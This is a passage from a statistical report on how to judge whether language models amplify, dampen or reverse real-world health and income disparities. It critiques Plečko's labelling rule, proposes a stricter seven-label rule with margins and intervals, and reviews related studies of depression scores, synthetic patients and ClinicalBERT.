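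## Labelling the difference: amplification, dampening and reversal

Plečko labels an effect using only its value in the survey, S, and its value in the model's data, M. The label is reversal if the signs differ. If the signs match, the label is amplification when $|M| > |S|$ and dampening when $|M| < |S|$.

He also records the direction of each survey effect. Under his coding of outcomes, seven of the nine are *disadvantages* for the protected group (positive). The other two, the direct effect for marijuana and the spurious effect for diabetes, are *advantages* (negative).

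The direction matters because the same label can move a group's rate either way. Here are invented model effects for a disadvantage and an advantage of 4 points each:

| | Survey | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | +4 | +6 | +2 | −2 |
| Advantage | −4 | −6 | −2 | +2 |

A model makes a group look worse off than it is in the survey when it amplifies the group's disadvantage, or when it dampens or reverses the group's advantage. For example, nearly all the models dampened or reversed the lower diabetes risk that Black and Hispanic adults have because they are younger. The results for the marijuana advantage were mixed.

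### The results for ten models

Each model has 27 labels, one for every combination of three effects, three stages and three surveys. The table starts with the model that has the most reversals.

| Model | Reversed | Dampened | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 30% | 56% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
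| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 44% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7% | 48% | 44% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 7% | 56% | 37% |

Across all ten models, 33% of the labels are amplification, 47% dampening and 20% reversal.

Plečko writes that the percentages in the table are shares of the disadvantage-direction effects. Each model has 21 of those, and no count out of 21 gives 7%, since one is 5% and two are 10%. All 30 percentages are multiples of 1/27, so the table almost certainly covers all 27 effects, including the advantages. The "amplified" column is therefore not the share of disadvantages that a model made worse.

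The table also pools three subjects. A third of the labels concern the incomes of men and women, so a reader interested in health can't tell how a model did on diabetes alone. Every label counts equally, whether the survey effect behind it is 0.2 or 10.4 points. The three stages also overlap because they all use the model's rule for the outcome, so one error in that rule can produce three labels.

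Some of the reversals are very weak. Gemma 3 27B has seven, three of them for marijuana. One of these is the direct effect of 4.3 points. The other two are indirect effects of −1.1 ± 1.2 and −0.4 ± 1.8, compared with 0.2 ± 0.7 in the survey. Neither the two indirect effects nor the survey figure is distinguishable from zero.

### How a perfectly faithful model would score

The rule has no label for a match. Two estimates from samples are almost never exactly equal, so even a model that reproduced the real world perfectly would almost always get one of the three labels. The rule also doesn't account for sampling error, although three of the nine survey effects can't be told apart from zero.

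It is possible to work out roughly how a perfect model would score. Assume that the true effects equal the survey's estimates, that the model shares them exactly, and that the survey's and the model's estimates have independent errors of the same typical size. If an effect's true value is μ and its standard error is σ (the 95% margin divided by 1.96), an estimate has the right sign with probability

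$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two estimates have opposite signs when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p). For the three weak effects, this gives:

| Effect | Survey | Chance that one estimate has the right sign | Chance of a false reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, indirect | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 71% | 41% |
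| Income, indirect | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 67% | 44% |
| Income, spurious | 0.5 ± 2.7 | 64% | 46% |

For each of the other six effects, the chance of a reversal is below 0.1%. Averaged over all nine, about 15% of a faithful model's labels would be reversals. When the signs match, each estimate is equally likely to be the larger one, so about 43% of all labels would be amplification and 43% dampening.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 44% amplification, 44% dampening and 11% reversal, and Llama 3 8B scored 41%, 44% and 15%. The shares alone can't establish whether a model is faithful, because a faithful model and one with large errors in both directions could produce the same shares. The exact benchmark for a faithful model depends on the assumptions. If the survey's estimates had no error, a faithful model would score about 50%, 39% and 11%.

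Larger samples would make false reversals rarer, but about half of a faithful model's effects would still be labelled amplification and the other half dampening, even if the differences were a hundredth of a point.

A faithful model is unlikely to produce a very high share of reversals, because only nine of the 27 labels (the three weak effects at three stages) could easily be reversals by chance. Qwen 3.5 27B has 12 reversals, so at least three of them must involve effects that the survey measured clearly.

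Small differences between models can substantially change the share of effects that receive each label. Plečko measures the distance between two models by adding the absolute differences between their 27 effects. The closest pair, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, differ by a total of 0.35. If he recorded the effects as proportions, the average difference is only 1.3 percentage points per effect. Yet the rule labels 44% of Llama's effects as dampened and 56% of Ministral's.

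The sizes of the differences, with their margins of error, are more informative than the labels. The rule labels Gemma's nine marijuana effects as four amplifications, two dampenings and three reversals, but only two of the nine differ from the survey by more than the margin of error. These are the direct effect (by 8.1 ± 3.4 points) and the spurious effect (by 4.9 ± 3.4 points), both at the stage where Gemma supplied the mediators and the outcome. For Qwen 3.5 27B on diabetes, at least five of the nine effects differ by more than the margin of error. For a faithful model, about one effect in 20 would do so by chance.

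### Differences and ratios

Plečko measures effects as differences in percentage points, but health researchers often use ratios, and the choice of measure can change the label. Suppose a survey finds a condition in 10% of the protected group and 5% of the comparison group, while the corresponding figures from a model are 30% and 22%. The model amplifies the disparity if it is measured as a difference, which rises from 5 to 8 percentage points, but dampens it if it is measured as a ratio, which falls from 2 to about 1.4.

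| | Survey | Model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 5 points | 8 points | amplification |
| Ratio of the rates | 2.0 | 1.4 | dampening |
| Odds ratio | 2.1 | 1.5 | dampening |
| Ratio of the rates without the condition | 0.95 | 0.90 | amplification |

The two main scales are connected by a simple formula:

$$\text{ratio} = 1 + \frac{\text{difference}}{\text{comparison group's rate}}$$

In the example, the difference grew by a factor of 1.6, but the comparison group's rate grew by a factor of 4.4, so the ratio fell. This can happen whenever a model overstates a condition for everyone. If the tester instead counts the people without the condition, as in the last row of the table, the ratio moves further from 1 and the label becomes amplification. Differences and odds ratios give the same label whichever way the tester codes the outcome.

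Similar conflicts occur in real results. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four models answer an eight-question depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as people with different incomes. The prompts described the low-income characters as on Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, so the best comparison is with real low-income adults on Medicaid.

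| | Low income, on Medicaid | High income | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.52 | 2.23 | 3.29 | 2.5 |
| Models | 9.73 | 4.98 | 4.75 | 2.0 |

The models amplified the difference and dampened the ratio, because they overstated depression in both groups.

The difference is the better scale for splitting a disparity into parts, because the direct, indirect and spurious differences add up to the total. It also gives the number of extra cases per 100 people. A ratio is more natural for a claim such as "twice as likely". A report should give both groups' rates so that readers can calculate either. Only the reversal label doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because a difference below zero always means a ratio below 1.

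### Amplifying the training data or amplifying the world

The term "bias amplification" is older than these comparisons with surveys, and it originally referred to a different standard. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of images that showed a woman:

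$$b(\text{cooking}, \text{woman}) = \frac{c(\text{cooking}, \text{woman})}{c(\text{cooking}, \text{woman}) + c(\text{cooking}, \text{man})}$$

Here c is the number of images with that combination. The figure for women cooking was 66% in the training photographs and 84% in the trained program's labels for new photographs. Zhao and colleagues called this increase amplification, and averaged such increases over all activities to get an overall score. They compared the program only with its training photographs, not with the share of cooking that women do in the real world.

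The 2017 measure depends on how many men and women the dataset contains. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) examined a collection in which men made up 71% of the people. Men made up 56% of the people in photographs with ovens, so the 2017 measure treated ovens as associated with men, even though a photograph of a woman was more likely to include an oven than a photograph of a man.

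Wang and Russakovsky therefore compared each rate with what one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated. They also separated two directions. One is the effect of the group on the predicted outcome, for which the basic quantity is

$$\Delta = P(\hat{T} = 1 \mid A) - P(T = 1 \mid A)$$

where A is the group, T is the outcome in the data and T̂ is the program's prediction. The other is the effect of the outcome on the predicted group. Keyboards show why the distinction is useful. The share of keyboard images labelled as showing men rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. This could have meant that the program was too ready to see keyboards near men. In fact it detected keyboards near men less often than it should have, and mistook people near keyboards for men. The error was in recognizing gender.

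A survey disparity belongs to the first direction, because it compares the outcome between given groups. The second direction corresponds to the reverse case that Plečko leaves out, such as inferring a person's race from their drug use. His labels also separate dampening from reversal, which the 2021 score combines. That score is positive for amplification and negative for the other two, so a negative value doesn't show whether the association got weaker or changed sign.

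Later definitions differ in their standard of comparison and their scale. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, defined amplification as a greater disparity than in the "underlying ground truth". *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on automated scoring of English learners' work, uses the change in the difference between groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) uses a measure on which 1 separates amplification from "deamplification". A statement that a model amplifies bias is therefore incomplete without the standard of comparison and the scale.

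Wang and Russakovsky showed how much the standard matters by scoring the same outputs against several. They used FitBERT, a program that fills in blanks in sentences, and measured how strongly it associated occupations with "he" or "she". These are the scores for predicting the pronoun from the occupation:

| Standard | Amplification score |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally likely | 0.137 ± 0.023 |
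| English Wikipedia, part of the training text | 0.037 ± 0.031 |
| US labor statistics | −0.125 ± 0.003 |

The program slightly amplified the associations in Wikipedia, but its associations were weaker than those in the workforce. Wang and Russakovsky warn against concluding that the program raises no fairness concerns, because it favored "he" overall.

A model can amplify a real health disparity while dampening the one in its training text. Suppose the rate of drug use is 2 percentage points higher among minority adults than White adults in a survey, 6 points higher in the text a model learned from, and 4 points higher in the model's stories. A developer who knew only the survey figure might look for a fault in the training method, even though the exaggeration comes from the text. If the difference in the text were 2 points, the training method would be a more likely cause.

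Training can introduce such errors. Leino and colleagues traced some amplification to programs that put too much weight on weakly informative features when training data were scarce. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification can change greatly during training, and that programs sometimes dampen a bias early on.

Amplification can also arise after training, when a program turns a probability into an answer. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A program learns these probabilities perfectly, then recommends everyone whose probability is at least 50%. It recommends every man and no women, so a difference of 2 percentage points becomes 100. A tester who recorded a language model's most likely answer instead of sampling could amplify a disparity in the same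 way, even if the model's probabilities were accurate.

Plečko's labels compare models only with the world. For most language models, outsiders can't measure the corresponding disparity in the training text, and access to the text would not be enough to show whether a model had amplified it. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training images. The generator seemed to amplify the links between gender and occupation considerably, but the amplification shrank drastically once the researchers accounted for differences in wording between the training captions and the prompts. For example, the captions often stated a person's gender, while the prompts did not.

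### When a change of sign counts as a reversal

A reversal is the most serious of the three labels, so it needs the strongest evidence. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a drug seems to help one group of patients and harm another. In 1985 Gail and Simon published a test that distinguishes differences in the direction of an effect from differences in size alone. Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* implements it in the statistics program R and requires only the estimates and their standard errors, so readers can apply it to published results.

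With only two estimates, the test is whether their 90% intervals lie entirely on opposite sides of zero. Gemma's direct effect for marijuana passes easily (p = 0.002). The indirect effect changes from 0.2 in the survey to −1.1 in Gemma, but this does not pass (p = 0.29), mainly because the survey estimate is so uncertain.

Statistical significance can still mislead when estimates are imprecise. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two kinds of error. A *Type S* error is a significant result with the wrong sign, and a *Type M* error is a significant result that overstates the size of the effect. Both depend on *power*, the probability that a study will find a significant result. At 80% power, a wrong sign is practically impossible and the average overstatement is 12%. Overstatement becomes a problem below 50% power, and wrong signs become a problem below 10%.

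Their example is a study of about 3,000 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research suggested that any real difference was well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, significant results from such a study would overstate its size eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

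The same calculation shows that Gemma's final direct effect of −1.0 ± 8.3 is too imprecise to be very informative. If Gemma's true effect were exactly the survey's −3.8, a test this imprecise would find a significant effect only about 15% of the time. Significant estimates would average about 10.5 points in size, 2.8 times the true value. Each would have to exceed 8.3 points, so the published rule would label any with the right sign as amplification, even though Gemma's true effect matched the survey's.

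*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these error rates don't help researchers interpret results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size. The two approaches work well together for labelling, because Gelman and Carlin's calculation shows when an apparent reversal is untrustworthy, and a minimum size keeps trivial differences from being labelled.

### Showing that an effect is missing

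A disparity may exist even when its estimate is near zero, because the data may be too noisy to detect it. To show that any disparity is negligible, a tester can use an *equivalence test*. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest disparity that would be too small to matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin on either side of zero, the tester can conclude that the disparity is negligible, with the usual 5% risk of error.

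Keough applied this test to racial differences in depression. In the population, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults. In the simulations, they scored 0.13 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.01. Keough declined to call this a reversal, because the interval includes zero. The equivalence test showed that the simulated difference was smaller than 0.33 points in either direction, but not that it was smaller than half that. This is good evidence that the models fail to reproduce the real difference, and weaker evidence that they produce no difference. The average also combines opposing results, since two of the four models gave differences of about 0.21 points in the same direction as the population, and the other two gave −0.39 and −0.56.

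In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested whether models reproduce differences between groups in two US opinion surveys. They counted a survey difference only if it was at least 5 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. If the model's difference met the same conditions, they labelled it *reproduced* when the sign matched and *reversed* when it didn't. They labelled every other case *missed*, and used an equivalence test to identify which of these differences were smaller than 5 points in the model's answers.

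In the first survey, the typical model reproduced 42% of the differences and missed 55%, even when its prompt described the respondent in detail. For about three in ten differences, a researcher using its answers would conclude that the groups differed by less than 5 points. A rule with only amplification, dampening and reversal would not have separated those cases from the others.

Wang, Shan and Ku's rule labels a model's difference "reproduced" whether it is half or twice the size of the survey's, so they also report size ratios. The rule has no label for a difference that exists only in the model. Its 5-point threshold is also too high for this purpose, since it would exclude six of Plečko's nine survey effects, including all three for marijuana.

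### A more careful rule

These ideas can be combined into a rule with seven labels. The tester chooses a margin m before seeing the results, based on the smallest difference that would matter for the intended use, and then applies three steps:

1. If the 90% interval for M − S lies within ±m, the effect is *reproduced*.
2. If not, and the 95% interval for M − S includes zero, the label is *undetermined*.
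3. Otherwise the model differs from the survey, and the label comes from the table below.

In the table, an effect is "negligible" if its 90% interval lies within ±m. It is "clear" if it isn't negligible and its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Survey effect | Model effect | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear, same sign, larger | amplified |
| Clear | Clear, same sign, smaller | dampened |
| Clear | Clear, opposite sign | reversed |
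| Clear | Negligible | erased |
| Negligible | Clear | introduced |
| Any other combination | | undetermined |

Here is the rule applied to four effects from the Gemma and Qwen case studies, with a margin of 2.5 points. The margins of error for M − S assume the survey and model errors are independent.

| Effect and what the model supplied | Survey | Model | M − S | Published rule | Careful rule |
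|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, marijuana, direct (mediators and outcome) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 4.3 ± 2.9 | 8.1 ± 3.4 | reversal | reversed |
| Gemma, marijuana, direct (everything) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | −1.0 ± 8.3 | 2.8 ± 8.5 | dampening | undetermined |
| Qwen, diabetes, direct (outcome only) | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 0.2 ± 2.1 | −5.5 ± 2.9 | dampening | erased |
| Qwen, diabetes, indirect (outcome only) | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 1.8 | amplification | reproduced |

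Only the first of these results keeps its label. Gemma's final direct effect becomes undetermined because its margin of error is so wide. "Dampening" understates the finding for Qwen's direct effect, since almost none of the survey's 5.7 points remain. The published rule counts Qwen's indirect effect as a distortion, although it is a success.

None of the four labels covers an introduced effect, which appears in the model but isn't detectable in the survey. For example, a model might have an indirect effect of 5 ± 2 points for marijuana where the survey has 0.2 ± 0.7. The published rule would call this amplification, and the ratio would suggest a 25-fold exaggeration, even though the survey estimate can't be distinguished from zero.

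The labels depend on the margin. With a margin of 1.5 points instead of 2.5, both Qwen effects in the table would become undetermined, so a tester who picked the margin after seeing the data could also choose the labels. A hospital that plans to estimate caseloads from the output may need a margin of 1 point, while 5 points may be enough for a teacher who wants roughly realistic examples.

A tester who labels hundreds of effects should also use stricter intervals, to limit chance findings. With 99% intervals instead of 95%, the label for Qwen's direct effect when it supplied everything changes from reversed to undetermined, while Gemma's stays reversed. Qwen's effect is still clearly below the survey's, which the undetermined label doesn't show, so a tester should publish the difference and its margin of error next to the label.

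A model's average error can fall while the number of differences it reverses rises. When Wang, Shan and Ku added respondents' characteristics to the prompt, the average error of Llama 3.1 8B on group differences fell by 1.9 points, but the model reversed 104 more of those differences. Reporting only one of these results would have been misleading.

Under the same assumptions as before, the careful rule would label about half of a perfectly faithful model's effects as reproduced and at most 5% as departures from the survey. The rest would be undetermined, because 8,192 people are too few to confirm a match to within 2.5 points for most direct effects. If the survey's and the model's margins of error were both 1 point, the share labelled reproduced would rise to about 93%. Reducing an effect's margins from 2 points to 1 would take about four times as many respondents and stories.

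## What other comparisons with health statistics have found

Much research on bias in medical language models compares groups only with each other. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias whose results conflict. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented groups, while in another its diagnostic accuracy didn't differ significantly by race.

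Other researchers have compared models with population figures, as Plečko did, or with medical text. Most measured raw disparities without splitting them into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Several also worked in reverse, giving the model a disease and recording the race or sex of the patient it generated.

### Depression scores in 28,800 questionnaires

Keough's simulation of depression is the closest of these studies to a survey comparison. It combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 profiles, none of which gave an age. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 answered questionnaires as each person. Each model answered 30 times per profile under each of two wordings, one like a clinical record and one in the first person, for a total of 28,800 simulations. The models filled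 in the scores themselves, so the study needed no annotator.

The benchmark was the average depression score in NHANES from 2005 to 2018. The models overstated depression in every group with a benchmark, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a scale from 0 to 24. US adults average about 3.0, while the simulated cisgender adults averaged about 7.0.

Some of this excess may come from the prompts, since the model is asked to answer as a patient in the clinical wording. Keough estimates that all primary-care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6, and comparing the model with them would reduce the excess from 4.0 points to between 1.4 and 2.4. An equal excess in every group wouldn't change the differences between groups.

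#### Race

To isolate race, Keough compared 96 pairs of averages, each matched on model, wording, gender, income level and relationship status. The Black–White gap differed in direction between models and averaged −0.13 points, compared with +0.33 in NHANES.

With all gender identities included, the models produced nearly the same average for Hispanic profiles (8.64) and White profiles (8.69). The gap between Asian and White profiles was larger and varied by model: −0.35 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.90 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.98 for GLM-4.7 and −1.54 for Gemini 3 Flash.

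The labels for these differences depend on the benchmark. Keough's *PsychBench*, an earlier version of the study, put the average at 3.21 for Black adults and 3.19 for White adults, a gap of 0.02 points. Recalculating the averages from individual survey records raised the gap to 0.33. The models' answers hadn't changed, but a mismatch that had looked trivial now meant that the models had missed a disparity. The earlier benchmarks were −0.04 for the Hispanic–White gap and −0.96 for the Asian–White gap. By those figures, the models matched the Hispanic–White gap. DeepSeek and GLM also matched the Asian–White gap, while GPT-4o-mini dampened it and Gemini amplified it. These matches are provisional because the same set of benchmarks missed nearly all of the Black–White gap.

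A more basic problem with the racial comparison is that the simulated difference holds income fixed, as a direct effect does, while the NHANES difference is unadjusted. Black adults have lower incomes on average, and people with low incomes report more depression, so income may account for much of the 0.33 points.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share of people with low rather than high incomes is 15 percentage points larger among Black adults. The gap in depression between low and high incomes is 2.02 points in NHANES and 4.75 in the models. Ignoring age and everything else, the parts would be:

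| | NHANES | Models, given realistic incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Through income | 0.15 × 2.02 = 0.30 | 0.15 × 4.75 = 0.71 |
| Remainder | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| Raw Black–White gap | 0.33 | 0.58 |

On these assumptions, the models would be nearly right about people with equal incomes, and would amplify the raw gap if the profiles had realistic incomes. The published comparison, however, would suggest that the models had erased or reversed the gap. The 15 points are invented, but the example shows why the −0.13 and the 0.33 aren't enough to tell whether the models amplified, dampened or reversed the gap. An analyst could find out by adjusting the NHANES gap for income, gender and relationship status.

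#### Income and sex

The low-income prompts describe people on Medicaid, but the NHANES income gap of 2.02 points also includes low-income adults who aren't. This matters because people can qualify for Medicaid through a disability, which often goes with depression. Adults with household incomes below $35,000 average 4.02 points, while those who are also on Medicaid average 5.52. The models' gap exceeds the NHANES income gap by 2.73 points but exceeds the matched gap of 3.29 points given earlier by only 1.46, so the prompts' wording accounted for nearly half of the original excess.

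The rest is probably real amplification. The largest standard error among the main benchmarks is about 0.08 points, far too small to explain an excess of 1.46. The income gap also changed little when Keough revised the benchmarks, from 2.10 to 2.02. Here again, the population gap is raw, while the simulated gap holds other characteristics fixed. People with low incomes are more likely to be single, which may raise their scores, so adjusting the population gap would probably make it smaller and the amplification larger.

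Cisgender women scored 0.84 points higher than cisgender men in the simulations. The benchmark difference in the earlier version was 0.70 points, so the models came close to the real difference.

#### Spread, repeat runs and alcohol

A model can reproduce the gap between two groups' average depression scores but dampen the gap in their rates of depression. A score of 10 or more is the usual threshold for moderate depression. DeepSeek's scores had a standard deviation of 1.65, compared with 3.94 in the population, and 87% of them lay between 5 and 9. Suppose two groups average 5 and 6 points in both the population and the model's output, and the scores follow a bell curve. With the population's spread, about 13% and 19% would reach the threshold, a gap of 6 percentage points. With DeepSeek's spread, the shares would be 0.3% and 1.7%, a gap of 1.4 points.

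Small racial gaps are also hard to measure when models change. Eight months after the first simulations, Keough repeated 12 of the profiles, using close substitutes for two model versions that were no longer available. The profiles' averages changed by a mean of 0.23 points and by at most 0.50. Changes of that size matter little for an income gap of several points but could hide a racial gap of 0.33.

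The study also included AUDIT-C, a three-question test of alcohol use scored from 0 to 12. Scores of at least 4 for men and 3 for women indicate hazardous drinking. The simulated people averaged about 4.2, so the typical one would count as a hazardous drinker. The answers were also unstable, with two runs of the same prompt putting the person in different risk categories nearly half the time, compared with about a third of the time for depression. Keough doesn't report alcohol scores by race or sex, so we can't tell from them whether the models amplify a disparity in drinking.

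### Patients invented for a diagnosis

An older line of research starts from the disease. In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Travis Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe patients with named conditions and compared the patients' race and sex with US figures. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) revisited the results for 18 diseases. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients most for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It also greatly overrepresented Asian patients for hepatitis B.

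In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 15 heart and circulatory conditions. They ran ten prompts 100 times each per condition, generating 15,000 patients with GPT-4 and another 15,000 with the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. For example, 88% of its patients with hypertension were men, compared with about 49% of real patients.

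GPT-4o did better but was still far from the US figures. It overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by 17. Men made up 93% of its heart attack patients, compared with about 61% of real ones.

These figures are shares of patients, whereas a survey disparity compares rates of disease between groups. Converting one to the other requires the share of men among people in general:

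$$\frac{P(\text{ill} \mid \text{man})}{P(\text{ill} \mid \text{woman})} = \frac{P(\text{man} \mid \text{ill})\,/\,P(\text{woman} \mid \text{ill})}{P(\text{man})\,/\,P(\text{woman})}$$

Men are about 49% of the US population and about 49% of people with hypertension, so men and women have nearly the same rate. If GPT-4 normally wrote about equal numbers of men and women, the 88% share of men among its hypertension patients would imply that men have hypertension about seven times as often as women. But GPT-4 may write mostly about men whenever someone asks for a patient. If 85% of its patients were men regardless of the disease, the implied ratio would be only about 1.3, and the main error would be that it writes about too many men overall, rather than how it links sex to hypertension.

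Men were overrepresented to a similar degree across most of the 15 conditions. This fits a general tendency to write about men, but it also fits a stereotype that heart patients are men. Krieger and colleagues don't separate these explanations. A tester could do so by asking for patients without naming a disease, and for patients with conditions unrelated to the heart.

Krieger and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which probably added to the skew. If the model chose a patient's sex with a single word, 88% men at 0.7 would correspond to about 80% at 1, still far above 49%.

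Results for depression differed between the two ways of asking. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that major depression and generalized anxiety are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, which would make roughly 60% to 67% of patients women. The models in that study assigned such cases almost entirely to women, across different prompts and repeated samples. When Keough instead specified the sex and asked for depression scores, the gap between women and men was close to the real one.

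The models were not all the same, which could explain some of the contrast. The answer format is probably another cause. A model that always picks the more likely sex turns a 60% share into 100%, as in the earlier hiring example, while a model that gives a score can express a small difference directly. So a model that makes nearly all its depressed patients women would not necessarily exaggerate women's risk of depression if asked to estimate that risk.

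### Ranking groups by disease

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested whether models rank groups correctly by disease prevalence. They wrote ten sentence templates stating that a disease is common in a particular group in the United States. For each racial or gender group, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each sentence, then ranked the groups by their averages. They compiled 89 diseases, but CDC's National Health Interview Survey had suitable prevalence figures for only 15.

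They compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which counts the pairs of groups that appear in the same order in both rankings (C) and the pairs that appear in opposite orders (R):

$$\tau = \frac{C - R}{C + R}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and 0 means half the pairs are reversed. Across open models that included Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, the median was −0.05 and the highest value was 0.33, so even the best result had about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. In this report's terms, each such pair is a reversal of a raw disparity, although tau gives small and large disparities the same weight.

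The test probably makes the models look worse than they are. Its sentences describe who patients usually are, while the survey figures are rates within each group. Hansen and colleagues list the US population as about 58% White and 12% Black. If 8% of White people and 12% of Black people had diabetes, 1,000 residents would include about 46 White and 14 Black people with diabetes. A model could correctly favor the sentence saying that diabetes patients are usually White, and the test would count its ranking of the groups as wrong.

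This can't explain all the errors. Hispanic people are the second-largest group in those population figures, but the smaller research models in *Cross-Care* ranked them second from last for almost every disease. Rankings also changed with the language of the prompt, even though every version was about the United States. Qwen1.5 favored Asian people in Chinese and English and Black people in Spanish and French. None of the further training methods Chen and colleagues tested, including training on medical text, brought the rankings closer to real prevalence.

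### How far training text explains the departures

In *Cross-Care*, Chen and colleagues counted how often disease names appeared near words for each group in The Pile, a public collection of text. They then tested two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, that were trained only on that collection. The models' rankings usually matched these counts better than they matched real prevalence, especially for gender.

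The match for race was still poor. The text mentioned Indigenous people second least often for 86 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked Hispanic people second lowest for nearly all of them. Larger models generally matched the text's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones, and the match was no better for diseases that the text mentioned often.

Hansen and colleagues did a similar count in RedPajama, a 1.2-trillion-token collection modeled on the training text of Meta's first Llama model. Only about 8% of disease mentions had a racial term within the surrounding 100 words. Of those racial terms, 46% were terms for Black people, nearly four times their share of the population. Some of the excess may come from "black" used as a color, or from writers who mention race only when a patient isn't White.

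The text explained some of GPT-4's errors better than others. Both the text and GPT-4 overrepresented Black people in connection with hypertension, but GPT-4 did so by a much larger margin. For tuberculosis, GPT-4 overrepresented Hispanic patients, although the text underrepresented them. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training text, so some of the mismatch may come from using a substitute.

Counts of nearby words are also a crude measure of what text contains. A sentence stating that hypertension is more common among Black adults raises the count as much as a sentence denying it. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small amount of text, or connect race to illness through something else, such as poverty.

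Comparing models trained on different text is a better test of whether training text matters. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a large healthcare collection with models trained on general web text, using questions about prescribing opioids. The healthcare models leaned towards prescribing opioids to American Indian and Alaska Native patients and away from prescribing them to elderly patients. The web-trained models showed a different pattern. This supports the view that training text matters, although the patterns also varied with the model's design. The study has no population data for comparison, and prescribing is not the same as drug use, so its results can't show whether the models amplified, dampened or reversed a survey disparity.

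Soetan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about training text in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. ClinicalBERT is an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, and its developers trained it on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted a race and sex, and measured how the probabilities of words such as "agitated" and "refused" differed from those for White men. Soetan then checked whether each word was more or less frequent in the notes of patients from the same racial group.

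Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 (66%) went in the opposite direction to the notes. This was true of 12 of the 15 differences for Black patients, 6 of 8 for Hispanic patients and 3 of 9 for Asian patients. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan calls these contradictions "bias amplification". In this report they would count as reversals, but only relative to the notes, since the audit doesn't compare the model with the population.

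Soetan concludes that the model itself generated most of the bias, but the evidence for this is weak. If the direction in the notes had no connection with the direction in the model, about half of the 32 differences would disagree by chance. A split at least as uneven as 21 of 32 would occur about 11% of the time if the differences were independent. They aren't, because many involve the same words, and this makes the evidence weaker still.

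The word frequencies also seem to come from very small samples. Every frequency for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, as it would be if the sample contained about 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, the samples would be about 2,400 words for Hispanic patients and 13,000 for Black patients. If so, "agreed" appeared seven times in the notes of Black patients, a rate of 5.38 per 10,000 words compared with 5.17 for White patients. One fewer appearance would have lowered the rate to 4.62 and turned two of the contradictions into agreements. The same is true of "agitated", which appeared six times.

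The audit's tables list 17 of the differences, and 16 can be checked against the published frequencies by race. Thirteen contradict those frequencies, but five of these depend on gaps of less than 0.25 per 10,000 words. The contradictions for "refused" and "requested" among Black patients have firmer support, because those words appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients'.

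Together, these studies show that word frequency in training text poorly predicts the disparities a model will produce. They don't show that the disparities arise independently of the training text, because none of them measures the claims about each group in that text. They also don't separate the effects of the original training text from those of later training, which can change how a model describes groups.

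### Which disparities grow and which vanish

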